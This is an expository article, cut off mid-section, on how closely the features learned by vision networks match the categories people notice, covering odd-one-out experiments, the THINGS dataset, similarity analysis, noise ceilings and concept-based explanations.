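# Learning the features people notice and explaining them in human terms

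## What it means to learn human features and explain with them

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "lizard", by passing numbers through many layers of arithmetic. Training adjusts the network's internal settings until its outputs fit a large collection of examples, so nobody writes its rules by hand. In the process, the network learns to encode whatever properties of the inputs help with the fit. Some of these are properties people would pick out too, but many are not.

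Researchers who work on this gap want networks to represent what people notice, so that they treat a lizard as more like a snake than a lettuce. They also want systems that can give explanations in those terms, such as why a photograph got its label or why one patient with pneumonia is in more danger than another. The second goal depends on the first, because an explanation that mentions "animal" can only be true of a network if something inside the network corresponds to animals.

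### A lizard among the plants

At each layer, a network computes a list of numbers (activations) for a photograph, which is the photograph's representation at that layer. If we read these numbers as coordinates, each photograph is a point in a space with many dimensions. Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, describe this space as a map on which two sheep lie close together and a sheep and a cake lie far apart.

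The map need not be one that a person would draw. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, looked at where ViT-B, a standard image classifier, places lizards, and found them close to some plants and fruits. The pictures share a texture, a colour or a background. People put lizards with the other animals, however green the lizard and however leafy the branch it sits on. (Retraining on human judgments moves the network's lizards over to the animals as well.)

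A feature is a property of inputs that a network encodes, usually as one unit (a single number in the list) or one direction in the space. For instance, ViT-B might have a direction along which green, finely patterned pictures score high, so a lizard on a branch would score high along with ferns. A concept is a property or category that a person can recognise in new cases, whether or not there is a word for it. Categories are concepts that sort things into kinds, and people's categories nest, so the same creature is a gecko, a lizard, a reptile and an animal.

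Human-salient features are the properties that people notice and use when they compare, sort or name things. Whether a feature is salient depends on what the person is doing as well as on the picture. Everyone can see that the lizard is green, and someone matching paint might care only about that. But Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) found in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* that when people judge which objects belong together, they go mostly by what a thing is and much less by how it looks. The networks in their study relied much more on appearance.

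The classifier can place the lizard oddly, next to the lettuces, without losing accuracy, because it is trained only to tell lizards apart from the other labels on a list. Muttenthaler and colleagues report that vision models capture similarities between close relatives, such as breeds of dog, far better than broader similarities, such as those between dogs and fish. Lampinen and Greff note that a model that can identify hundreds of makes of car may still miss what a car has in common with an airplane.

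The disagreement shows up in an odd-one-out task, where a person or a model picks which of three items differs most from the other two. Given a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people pick the starfish. Most vision models pick the cat, because they rely more on background colour and texture. Representational alignment is the degree to which a network and people agree on which things are similar. The term does not refer to agreement on values.

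### Predictive features that no person would use

Background and texture are at least visible. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that classifiers also rely on features that people cannot see at all. They define a feature very broadly, as any function f that assigns a number to an image x. Take a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and scale every f to have mean zero and variance one. The feature is ρ-useful if

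E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, with ρ > 0,

which means that on average it correlates with the correct label at least to the degree ρ. It is robustly useful if some correlation survives when an adversary may alter each image by a small amount δ, chosen to do the most damage:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, with γ > 0.

Many features are useful but not robustly useful. Ordinary training rewards only the correlation in the first formula, so it doesn't favor a pair of ears over a faint pixel pattern that predicts the label equally well.

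The best evidence from Ilyas and colleagues is a training set that looks mislabelled throughout. They took photographs, chose a new class for each, and changed the pixels very slightly, just enough for an existing classifier to assign the new class. They then labelled each picture with that class, so a person sees a dog labelled "cat" or a truck labelled "bird". A network trained on this set nevertheless did well on ordinary, correctly labelled test photographs. It must have learned from the invisible changes, because in one version of the set the new classes were random and nothing visible usefully predicted them.

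Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, doubt that such patterns should be called features. They built image sets that contained mainly robust or mainly non-robust features, and trained networks on each in four ways. One used labels, and the other three used only images, training the network to match altered copies of a picture, fill in masked patches or remove noise. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the robust features kept at least 79% of the full photographs' performance under every training method. The non-robust features worked well with labels, but kept only 31% in their worst case. Li and colleagues conclude that the non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one style of training. That seems right about how well the patterns describe pictures in general. The practical problem remains, because a network trained on labels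 can still rely on them, and someone may want that network's decisions explained.

Not every strange error is evidence of a strange feature, though. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) identifies cases in which a tiny change fools a network without adding or removing any feature of the data. These errors seem to come from flaws specific to one set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues had also allowed for this possibility.

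There is also a philosophical question about whether using these invisible features is a flaw in the network. People may miss them only because their eyesight is not sharp enough, or because the patterns spread across the whole image. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether we would use them in our own categories if we could recognise them. If we would, the mismatch is evidence about human perception as much as about machine error.

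### Why important pixels are not enough

A common way to explain an image classifier's output is a saliency map, a heat map laid over the image that shows how much each pixel contributed. If the map highlights a lizard's back, the viewer still has to decide whether the classifier responded to the green color, the scales or the curve of the spine. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) object in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* that pixel weights are at the wrong level of abstraction, because they show which parts of one image mattered, while people think in groups of similar cases that carry over to new images.

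Yeh and colleagues describe an experiment that supports this. The images showed objects such as cabs and cucumbers with a caption printed at the bottom, and the experimenters produced some models that used only the caption and others that used only the object. Fifty crowdworkers then looked at saliency maps and said which of the two a model was using. They were right 52% of the time, which is about chance. When they instead saw scores for named concepts, computed from concept vectors (directions in the representation that each stand for one concept), they were almost always right. The set-up favored the concept scores, since the experimenters knew beforehand which two concepts to offer. But this was also about as easy a question as a saliency map could be used to answer.

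### Matching, understandable, faithful

Suppose a system explains itself with a concept, reporting that it grouped two pictures because both show animals. The quality of this explanation depends on three things that people often confuse. The first is whether the feature behind the word matches the human category by responding to the same cases. The second is whether a person can understand the feature. The third is whether the explanation is faithful, meaning it describes what the network computes and not merely what sounds plausible.

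Weld and Bansal (2018) offer a usable test of understanding in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*: a person understands a model to the degree that they can predict how changing a feature will change the output.

A network's feature can match people's judgments without being understandable or predictable to them. The network trained on the mislabeled photographs has a "cat" output that agrees fairly well with people about ordinary pictures of cats. But people can't tell from those pictures what drives the output or predict which tiny change would flip it, and it would be false to explain the output by the cat's whiskers.

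A feature can be understandable without matching a human category or being faithfully explained by one. In VGG-16, an older image classifier, Mahner and colleagues found a dimension that looks like "animal". Cages and mesh also score high on it, and some pictures of animals score low. Someone who sees these cases can probably understand the dimension as roughly animals and things found around them. But people don't use a category that includes and excludes the same things, and "because it is an animal" doesn't faithfully explain an empty cage's score.

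A printout of every multiplication that led to the label "lizard" would be faithful by construction, but no reader could follow it, and the individual numbers in it need not correspond to any category.

Of these properties, being understandable is most easily mistaken for the others. Weld and Bansal point out that when engineers explain a complex system through a simpler one, the simpler one necessarily works differently, and the user has no obvious way to know what it leaves out. They also cite psychological findings that give reason to worry about judging explanations by how well people like them. People prefer an explanation with one clause to a conjunction even when the conjunction is more probable, and hearing an explanation for a claim makes them think the claim is more likely.

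An explanation can also be true but too incomplete to be useful. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a model that takes independent features, each equally likely to be yes or no, and outputs whether the number of yeses is odd. Someone who knows all but one of the features can still only guess the output.

An explanation that is both meaningful to people and faithful to the model can teach people something about the subject itself. Weld and Bansal describe a model that predicts the risk of dying from pneumonia by adding separate terms for features such as age, so a doctor can see what each one contributes. The term for asthma lowered the predicted risk, which no physician would accept as a medical fact. The model's developers checked the data and concluded that asthma patients probably did better because they got prompt and aggressive treatment. Doctors already had words for every feature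 in that model, but an image classifier starts from pixels and may learn features that people have no words for. Ilyas and colleagues therefore hold that getting explanations that are both meaningful and faithful requires attention to how the network is trained. Simplifying only the explanation hides the features the network uses to make its predictions.

### Shared concepts before shared values

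Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024) say in *Concept Alignment* that shared concepts matter for more than explanation. Most discussion of aligning AI with people concerns values, and they argue that people and machines must share concepts before they can share values. Their main premise is that a person's values depend on the concepts they use to understand a situation. In a classic finding they borrow, a young child who watches someone pour the same amount of juice into a short glass and a tall one believes that the tall glass holds more. Even if the child and an adult both want fair shares, they will disagree about what a fair share is.

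Rane and colleagues argue that a shared vocabulary can hide differences between what people and machines mean by a word. One image classifier learned to apply the label "wolf" to the snow behind the wolves. Rane and colleagues also cite the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's story of a linguist who hears a speaker say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word could mean a rabbit, an undetached rabbit part, or a momentary stage of a rabbit, and everything the speaker does is consistent with all three meanings.

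An earlier paper, *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), formalises the argument by considering a machine that infers what a person wants from what she does. Alice prefers the bakery to the fast-food place, but she can reach the bakery's courtyard only through a building that she does not realise is unlocked, so she buys fast food. A standard observer assumes that she plans with a correct picture of the city. It estimates P(R | ζ), the probability of her preferences R given her path ζ, and concludes that she likes fast food better. The alternative is to estimate P(R, T̃ | ζ), the joint probability of her preferences and T̃, the city as she believes it to be. The upper bound on the loss from leaving out T̃ is proportional to the mismatch between her picture and the real city, multiplied by γ/(1 − γ)², where γ is the weight given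 to future rewards. That factor is 90 at γ = 0.9 and 9,900 at γ = 0.99.

In grid simulations, the observer that ignored Alice's picture was confidently wrong in this situation, and the joint observer was right. Of 100 people who watched the same paths, 70% also got this hard case right, compared with 98% or 99% in the other three cases. The grids were tiny, and the programmers had told the joint observer which misconception to look for. The result also supports a weaker claim than the slogan. The joint observer had to represent Alice's concepts while keeping its own, more accurate picture of the city.

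One objection is that people can check a system's behaviour without knowing its concepts. If it does what they want in test after test, it hardly matters what "wolf" corresponds to inside it. Quine's argument also applies between people, and they cooperate anyway. Rane and colleagues more or less grant this last point, since the standard they propose is the degree of shared understanding that people can reasonably expect of each other. They reply that people have similar bodies and experience, so they can assume a lot about one another that they cannot assume about a machine. They add that training a model on human ratings of its outputs works at the level of behaviour, and nobody knows whether it produces human-like concepts.

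Mahner and colleagues provide some evidence for the worry. In a sizable fraction of odd-one-out choices, the network and people gave the same answer from strongly different representations. Tests made up of such cases would not reveal the difference. A photograph of a wolf on grass would expose the snow detector, but someone has to think of taking it, which is much easier for a person who already suspects which concept is wrong. This is a good reason to look inside the network as well as test it. It does not show that shared concepts are strictly necessary, because a sufficiently varied set of tests could in principle catch the same faults.

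## How people's categories are measured and compared with a network's

Anyone with access to a network can read its representation of a photograph directly, but psychologists have to infer what a person notices from which things they group together, which properties they list, and where they look. The odd-one-out task is probably the most useful method for comparing people with networks, because a network can take the same test.

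### From three pictures to a table of similarities

In an odd-one-out trial, a person sees photographs of, say, a lizard, a fish and a leaf, and clicks on the one that least belongs. Someone who picks the leaf has also judged the lizard and the fish to be the most similar pair. She doesn't have to give a reason or rate the similarity, and nobody tells her what kind of similarity to look for.

Changing the third picture brings out different properties of the other two. Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019) give the example of a tomato in *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior*. Next to milk and a table, the tomato goes with the milk, since both are food. If wine replaces the table, the milk may go with the wine instead. Next to a lipstick and a rock, the tomato could go with the lipstick because both are red, or with the rock because people can throw both.

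Researchers average over these contexts to get a single similarity for two objects. The similarity is the fraction of trials containing both objects in which people paired them. If the lizard and the fish appeared together in eight trials, each with a different third object, and people paired them in six, their similarity is 6/8 = 0.75. The similarities for all pairs fill a table with one row and one column per object.

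A network's table can be computed without running trials. A common measure of similarity between two pictures is the dot product of their representations, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. Among three pictures, the network's odd one out is the one that isn't in the most similar pair.

People are less regular than this. Different people give different answers to the same three pictures, and sometimes the same person does, so a model of human choices has to deal in probabilities. If S_ij is the similarity of objects i and j, Zheng and colleagues set the probability that people judge i and j the most alike, with k as the odd one out, at

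P(i, j) = exp(S_ij) / [exp(S_ij) + exp(S_ik) + exp(S_jk)].

This is the softmax of the three similarities, a standard way to turn numbers into probabilities that add up to one. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026), which concerns language models that also take images, uses the same rule.

Suppose a network gives lizard and leaf a similarity of 2.0, lizard and fish 1.0, and fish and leaf 0.5. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.65, which add up to 11.76. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of about 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. Lizard and leaf are the most probable pair, so the fish is the network's odd one out. Most people would choose the leaf, which has a probability of only 0.23 under the network's similarities.

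The probabilities depend only on the gaps between the similarities. Adding ten to all three changes nothing, while doubling all three raises the top probability from 0.63 to 0.84. Zheng and colleagues therefore put no upper limit on the similarities, so that the model can also describe pairs that practically everyone groups together.

### THINGS and the dimensions behind the choices

The standard collection of these judgments uses THINGS, a database of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) reports 4.70 million odd-one-out judgments from 12,340 people recruited on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each kind of object appeared as a single photograph without a caption. The workers earned ten cents for twenty trials and typically took just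 under three seconds per trial. The researchers discarded about 15% of the original data, mainly from people who answered implausibly fast or repetitively.

There are 1.06 billion possible triplets of 1,854 objects, so even this collection covers less than half a percent of them. Zheng and colleagues assume that people's choices follow some simpler structure, without which the judgments about some triplets could not be used to predict the rest. In their method, SPoSE (sparse positive similarity embedding), each object has a score on each of a few dozen dimensions, and the similarity of two objects is the dot product of their scores. Scores cannot be negative, so a score can stand for how much of some property an object has, and two objects become similar only by having properties in common.

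With only two dimensions, "animal" and "green", the lizard might score 1.5 and 1, the fish 1.5 and 0, and the leaf 0 and 1. Lizard and fish then have a similarity of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 because both are animals, lizard and leaf have a similarity of 1 because both are green, and fish and leaf have a similarity of 0. The choice rule therefore makes the leaf the odd one out with a probability of 0.72.

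In practice nobody tells the method that "animal" or "green" exists. It starts with random scores on 90 dimensions and adjusts them to make the following sum as small as possible:

−Σ log P(the pair that people chose) + λ Σ x.

The first part is large when the scores make people's actual choices improbable. The second part adds up all the scores x and multiplies the sum by λ, so a score stays above zero only if it improves the predictions enough to offset the penalty it adds. The penalty also helps remove duplicate dimensions. If two dimensions have identical scores, a single dimension with those scores multiplied by √2 would contribute exactly as much to every similarity, and its penalty would be about 1.41 times that of one original dimension instead of twice. Surplus dimensions therefore shrink towards zero, and the researchers discard them.

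Hebart, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Revealing the multidimensional mental representations of natural objects underlying human similarity judgments*, ended up with 49 dimensions from the first 1.46 million judgments. Any one object needs far fewer. *VICE* (2022), which introduces a successor to SPoSE, puts most of the predictive performance down to between 6 and 11 dominant dimensions per object. The full 4.70 million judgments gave 66 dimensions, some of which came from splitting earlier ones. The smaller dataset had run "plant-related" and "green" together, for instance, and the larger one separated them. (Anyone who wants to know why a network puts lizards among the lettuces will be glad of that.)

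The computer outputs each dimension as an unnamed column of numbers. Hebart and colleagues asked participants to label the 49 dimensions. In a commentary on the study, *How the mind sees the world* (2020), Riesenhuber reports that people labelled most of them easily and "highly consistently", with names such as "food-related" or "red". Other labels, such as "made of metal", "can contain" and "flammable", describe what an object is made of or what it can do (*Mental representations of objects reflect the ways in which we interact*, 2020).

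Agreement on a label is a fairly weak test, since people could agree on "food-related" and still disagree about whether a salt shaker belongs. Hebart and colleagues also ran a stronger test, which Riesenhuber describes. They showed people pictures that scored high and low on a dimension, without naming it, and asked them to rate other objects along it. These ratings could predict how similar people would find pairs of the objects, so people had evidently learned something close to the dimension from examples alone.

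I would be more careful about treating any particular list of dimensions as the list in people's heads.

Zheng and colleagues ran SPoSE eleven more times from different random starting points, and on average only about 39 of the 49 dimensions had a close match (correlation of at least 0.8) between two runs. The dimensions also depend on what people compare. *Core dimensions of human material perception* applied the same approach to 600 photographs of materials and found 36 dimensions, including "green" and "repetitive".

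A related worry is that people may judge the particular tomato in a photograph rather than tomatoes in general. *Comparing the Multidimensional Mental Representations of Object Images and Object Nouns* repeated the task with 1,388 written nouns, and the similarities correlated at 0.83 with those from pictures. So most of the similarity structure comes from the objects, though using words or pictures makes some difference.

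### Listing properties and marking regions

A more direct way to learn which properties people associate with a hammer is to ask them. Psychologists call the resulting collections property norms, and Zheng and colleagues describe two large ones. For the first, McRae and colleagues asked hundreds of people to name properties of 541 objects and collected 2,526 distinct properties. Those for "hammer" might include "is a tool", "is used on nails" and "is heavy". Devereux and colleagues later extended the approach to 638 objects and 5,929 properties in a collection known as CSLB.

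Unlike the odd-one-out data, these lists describe properties in words. But people list only what comes to mind. They tend to omit properties that most objects share, and without a context they overlook many others. For example, few people asked about tomatoes will mention that one can throw them. The lists also record whether a property is present but not to what degree, and they don't show which properties guide behaviour.

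Rating scales measure how strongly an object has a property. *THINGSplus* supplies ratings of the THINGS objects for properties such as heaviness, naturalness and how easy they are to grasp, and the ratings were consistent across people. But the experimenter has to choose the properties beforehand, so the method can't reveal one that nobody thought of.

The two kinds of data can be checked against each other. Zheng and colleagues tried to predict each of their 49 dimensions from the CSLB properties, and the median correlation between prediction and dimension was 0.58. For example, an "animal" dimension and a "made of metal" dimension corresponded well to properties people had listed. The properties still left a good deal unexplained, either because the dimensions blend several properties or because the lists omit some of what people respond to.

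None of these methods records which part of a picture a person used. Eye trackers provide some evidence of this by recording where a person's gaze rests and for how long, and researchers pool the records of many viewers into a heat map. However, people take in a lot that they don't look at directly. In the brain-scanning part of THINGS-data, participants kept their eyes on a cross in the centre of the screen while photographs appeared for half a second each. Hebart and colleagues could still identify the object's category from brain activity more accurately than chance, although a heat map of the participants' gaze would show only a dot in the middle of every picture.

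In ClickMe, an online game by Linsley and colleagues, a player sees a labelled photograph and paints over the parts that matter most for recognising the object. The game reveals only those parts to the player's partner, a neural network that tries to name the object. The researchers collected nearly half a million maps of the painted regions for pictures from ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs used to train many vision models.

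The maps record what players believe will help, which may differ from what their own visual systems use. Players could also learn what works on their particular partner. Like saliency maps, these maps show which region mattered but not which property of it. They record human judgments in the same format as a network's heat map, so researchers can lay one over the other.

### Comparing two tables

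A simple comparison counts how often the network and people choose the same odd one out. But this uses only the most similar pair in each triplet, while representational similarity analysis (RSA) uses the whole table of similarities between objects. RSA correlates the network's table with the human table for the same objects. It therefore works even though a network may have thousands of units and the human data 66 dimensions, with no way to say which unit corresponds to which dimension.

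The lizard, the fish and the leaf are the smallest useful example. The human column below comes from the two-dimensional example above, and the network column comes from the earlier example.

| Pair | People | Rank | Network | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard–fish | 2.25 | 1 | 1.0 | 2 |
| Lizard–leaf | 1.0 | 2 | 2.0 | 1 |
| Fish–leaf | 0 | 3 | 0.5 | 3 |

The usual choice is the Spearman correlation, which compares ranks and ignores the units in which each system measures similarity. The ranks here differ by 1, 1 and 0. With n pairs and rank differences d, the formula is 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)], which gives 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. The network therefore gets a middling RSA score even though it answers the only triplet incorrectly. It does correctly rank fish and leaves as the least similar pair. For all the THINGS objects, the same calculation covers about 1.7 million pairs.

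Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, use RSA to compare networks with the 66 THINGS dimensions. They use dissimilarities, calculated as one minus the correlation between two objects' lists of numbers, but the logic is the same. Testing every layer of a network and reporting the best result is a common source of inflated scores, because it in effect gives the network several attempts. To avoid this, Mehta and Bonner choose the layer using one set of objects and report its score on another.

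RSA reduces a comparison to one number, which leaves out some things that matter for explanation. In its classic form, as Hebart and colleagues point out, it gives every unit equal weight and requires someone to choose a measure of similarity. A network with a good "animal" direction might score poorly because hundreds of texture units outweigh that direction. A network might also score well just because it separates broad categories. *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models* used a table of 92 objects, averaged over 16 people, that fell into four main clusters. A model that encodes only which cluster each object belongs to can do well on such a table, and the networks in the study did no better than models built from categories.

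### The best score a model can reach

A raw score means little unless we know how much people agree with one another. The noise ceiling is the best score a model can be expected to reach, given how much people disagree.

Suppose ten people judge each of three triplets. On the first, nine choose the same item. On the second, seven do, and on the third the votes split four, three and three. A model has to give one answer per triplet, so it does best by always choosing the most popular one. It then matches 90%, 70% and 40% of the individual answers, so the highest average it can reach is 67%.

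Zheng and colleagues collected repeated judgments of 1,000 triplets and kept the 614 that still had at least 20 judgments after quality checks. The most popular answer received 67.3% of the judgments on average, which sets the ceiling on prediction. Their 49 dimensions predicted 63.7% of the answers, compared with 33.3% for guessing. That is roughly nine tenths of the distance from chance to the ceiling. Word representations computed from large collections of text reached 49.3% at best. In the later THINGS data, 66 dimensions predicted 64.1% of the answers, against ceilings of about 68%. The additional data barely changed the overall score but improved predictions of similarity within categories such as animals or vehicles.

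Small groups make this kind of ceiling look too high. If ten people guess at random among three items, at least four of them must choose the same one, so the most popular answer gets 40% or more when the true rate is 33%. For their Levels dataset, which tests similarity at several levels of abstraction, Muttenthaler and colleagues check whether each participant's answer matches the majority of the others, then average the results. This keeps a person's own vote from counting towards the majority she is compared with.

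Models sometimes exceed a ceiling of this kind because they are scored against the majority answer instead of individual answers. In the example of the three triplets, if the majority answer replaces the ten individual answers, a model that always picks the popular item gets 100%, while a typical person, who sometimes votes with the minority, agrees with the majority only 67% of the time. The ceiling is then an ordinary person's score, and a model can beat it by agreeing with the majority more often than an ordinary person does.

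This is how networks that Muttenthaler and colleagues had retrained on human judgments matched the majority in up to 68.6% of the broad comparisons in Levels, compared with 61.9% for people. The networks were good at predicting the group's most common answer, but this doesn't mean they understand human categories better than people do.

### What the averages leave out

A table of similarities assigns one number to each pair of objects, but people's similarity judgments depend on context. They can even be asymmetric, so that A seems more like B than B seems like A, whereas a dot product is the same in either order. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) cites Amos Tversky's 1977 evidence for both the context dependence and the asymmetry.

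Born and colleagues used judgments in which people saw a picture surrounded by eight others and picked the two most similar to it. They turned each trial into odd-one-out problems in which the two chosen pictures form the pair, any unchosen picture is the odd one out, and the central picture is the context. In one example, the three pictures show a dog, a canoe and a horse pulling a cart, and the context is a deer. People's choices make the canoe the odd one out, but a model with fixed similarities picks the dog because it groups the canoe and the horse-cart as vehicles.

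Their remedy is to let the context picture c change the similarity itself:

S_ij given c = x_iᵀ A_c x_j,

where x_i and x_j are the representations of the two pictures and A_c is a table of weights that a small network computes from the context. A deer can then turn up the directions in which animals resemble each other and turn down those for vehicles. This improved the prediction of human choices by up to 15% over a model with the context removed. The people in this experiment were comparing everything with the central picture, so the context had an unusually strong hold on them. In THINGS, the only context is the third object, and averaging over many third objects works reasonably well for that purpose. The average is a worse guide to what someone will notice when she has a particular task in mind.

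Averages also hide differences between people. When Hebart and colleagues showed people the same triplet twice, they repeated their own answers 86% of the time, compared with the ceiling of about 68% between people. Some of this consistency may come from memory, since the repeat came only 16 to 20 trials later, but the gap suggests that much of the apparent noise in the pooled data is stable disagreement. For example, one person may regularly judge by function and another by material. We can't learn much from the data about who does which, because the average participant made only about 380 judgments, spread over 1,854 objects.

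Experts are a special case of this. A birdwatcher and a beginner will presumably agree that a robin goes with an owl and not with a lamp. They are more likely to disagree about three small brown birds, but a random draw from 1,854 objects rarely produces such a triplet. Measuring what radiologists or chess masters notice would require pictures from their own field and judgments from enough of these experts to estimate a noise ceiling.

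Culture influences which objects people are asked to judge. Hebart and colleagues chose the THINGS objects to represent the nameable objects of American English, and they acknowledge that this may bias the results. Objects that matter in daily life elsewhere but lack a common English name were left out, so no dimension could come from them.

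## How closely features learned without human guidance match human categories

An ordinary vision network learns from labels, captions or the photographs alone, not from people's judgments of which things are similar, so any agreement with those judgments is a by-product of its training. That agreement ranges from little better than chance on some comparisons to about the level of agreement between people on others.

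### Three kinds of comparison

Muttenthaler and colleagues designed their Levels dataset to separate these comparisons. They used photographs from ImageNet, but first grouped its classes into 717 broader ones because ImageNet has so many dog breeds that a random sample would contain too many dogs. A coarse triplet has pictures from three different categories, such as a dog, a fish and a bus. A fine triplet has three pictures from the same category, so a person may have to choose among three photographs of one breed of dog. A category-boundary triplet has two pictures from one category and one from another.

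After excluding people who failed easy check questions or ran out of time too often, the researchers had answers from 473 participants. Each participant saw 330 triplets, and five people judged each triplet. The median answer took about two seconds for triplets at a category boundary and just over three for coarse and fine triplets. Participants matched the majority of the others 89% of the time at category boundaries, compared with 62% on coarse triplets and 66% on fine ones.

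The vision networks in the table below are all vision transformers, so they share a basic design and differ mainly in how they learned. The ViT models, which come in three sizes, learned to classify images using ImageNet's labels. The DINO models learned from photographs without labels or text. SigLIP learned to match photographs with captions, and CapPa learned to write captions. The table shows the percentage of triplets on which each model chose the same picture as most participants.

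| | Coarse | Fine | Category boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| ViT-S (small) | 40 | 51 | 92 |
| ViT-B (medium) | 36 | 46 | 89 |
| ViT-L (large) | 35 | 41 | 94 |
| CapPa | 43 | 49 | 70 |
| SigLIP | 47 | 53 | 82 |
| DINOv1 | 52 | 63 | 90 |
| DINOv2 | 57 | 58 | 90 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 55 | 59 | 89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61 | 61 | 90 |
| One participant | 62 | 66 | 89 |

ViT-L has the best score at category boundaries and the worst on coarse triplets, where it barely beats guessing. Its boundary score is less impressive than it looks, because Levels takes its categories from ImageNet and ViT-L was trained to separate those same categories. CapPa, which was trained on captions, scores only 70%.

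The networks' uncertainty doesn't closely follow people's either. Muttenthaler and colleagues compared how evenly each network spread its probabilities over the three possible answers with how long people took to decide. The rank correlations were moderate at category boundaries (0.21 to 0.43) but lower on coarse triplets (−0.01 to 0.18), where a network was often confident about a choice that people found hard.

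A network can score low in the table even if it has the relevant information, because the rest of its representation may outweigh it. Linearly reweighting SigLIP's representation to fit human judgments raises its coarse score from 47% to 68%, so it apparently had most of the information it needed. The same method raises ViT-B's score only from 36% to 41%, apparently because most of that information was missing.

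Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro are Google language models that also accept images. The researchers showed them the three pictures one after another and asked which was least similar to the others, using roughly the same instructions people had read. Muttenthaler and colleagues call both models especially weak on coarse triplets, which is fair in comparison with networks retrained on human judgments. But Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the majority 61% of the time, almost as often as a typical participant (62%). Google has since released newer models, so current systems can probably do at least this well.

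However, asking a model a question in words doesn't test the same thing as examining its representation. Gemini can answer that the bus is the odd one out because dogs and fish are animals, even if the part of it that processes images places the dog nearer to the bus than to the fish. The answer shows that the model can use the category, but it is little evidence of which features the model uses when nobody asks about similarity.

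### Texture, shape and what training rewards

A well-known explanation for classifiers' low scores is that they rely on texture, while people rely on shape. Geirhos and colleagues tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019), using pictures that combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that named one of the two, people chose the shape 96% of the time, and ResNet-50, a standard classifier, chose it 22% of the time.

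Geirhos and colleagues then trained the same kind of network on ImageNet pictures repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer helped predict the label. This network classified images by shape 81% of the time. The architecture can therefore learn to use shape, but in ordinary photographs texture predicts the label well enough that it doesn't need to.

Some much larger networks have closed most of this gap. Dehghani and colleagues (2023) reported in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* that their largest model classified images by shape 87% of the time. But a network that relies on shape can still group things differently from people. For example, a snake is shaped more like a garden hose than a tortoise, but people group it with the tortoise because both are reptiles.

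Increasing a network's size alone does not seem to bring its groupings closer to people's. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler et al., 2022) compared many networks with human similarity judgments and found that scale and architecture made essentially no difference to the match, while the training data and objective mattered a good deal.

The Levels scores fit this fairly well. ViT-B and DINOv1 have the same architecture and learned from the same photographs, but ViT-B was trained to predict their labels and DINOv1 was trained without them. DINOv1 scores 52% on coarse triplets, and ViT-B scores 36%. Among the three classifiers, the smallest does best. A plausible reason is that training on ImageNet's labels rewards a network only for telling classes apart, and a bigger classifier has more capacity to become very good at that.

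The problem may be the labels, since ImageNet's thousand classes are an odd sample of the world. Ecoset is a collection of about the same size with 565 classes, which its makers chose to be more natural in the hope of producing more human-like networks. Muttenthaler and colleagues trained four older architectures on each collection and concluded that the Ecoset versions were worse in most settings. But in their figures, the Ecoset versions did better in six of the twelve comparisons, including three of the four on coarse triplets. Still, none of them got above 46% on coarse triplets, so a better choice of classes did not solve the problem.

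### Which dimensions networks and people share

A score of 40% doesn't show which properties the network and people have in common. To find out, Mahner and colleagues treated VGG-16 like a participant in the THINGS experiment. They collected 20 million odd-one-out choices from the network, using 24,102 photographs of the same 1,854 objects, and extracted dimensions from these choices with the same method they used for the human choices. This produced 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people.

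The two similarity tables correlated at 0.55. When the dimensions were matched one by one, a few correlated at up to 0.80, and the remaining matches grew steadily worse. It took 40 of the network's dimensions to account for 95% of its agreement with the human table, so the overlap comes from many rough matches rather than a small set of shared concepts.

Two expert raters sorted the dimensions into visual ones (such as "round" or "green"), semantic ones (such as "food-related") and mixtures of both, without knowing which came from people. People's dimensions were mostly semantic, while VGG-16 and the four other networks the raters examined had far more visual and mixed ones. CLIP, which like SigLIP learned to match images with captions, also leaned towards visual dimensions, but less strongly. This suggests that captions help reduce the visual bias, though they did not remove it.

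Some of VGG-16's visual dimensions concern shape, including roundness, boxiness and tubes. This only slightly complicates the view that classifiers rely mainly on texture, because a classifier can encode shapes and still give them little weight when it picks a label.

A network's dimensions can pass the usual checks and still differ from human categories, which is worrying for anyone who wants to explain the network. Mahner and colleagues marked which regions of a photograph raised a dimension's score, generated new pictures to push the score as high as possible, and altered colours, shapes and backgrounds to see whether the score changed as expected. The results largely supported the names that people had given the dimensions. The researchers saw the differences only when they compared network and human dimensions side by side. For example, a dimension that looked like "string" also gave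 high scores to things that are not string-like, perhaps because they are thin and curvy. The checks tested whether a name described the pictures that researchers looked at, so a dimension could pass even if it represented a different category with the same clearest examples.

### The same lesson for children and a network

All these networks had finished learning before anyone compared them with people. In *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, Qiu and Leong (2026) instead had 24 children aged five to seven and a ResNet-18, a small image classifier, learn the same new categories. Each category had a made-up name, such as "modi", and was defined by shape, size or pattern.

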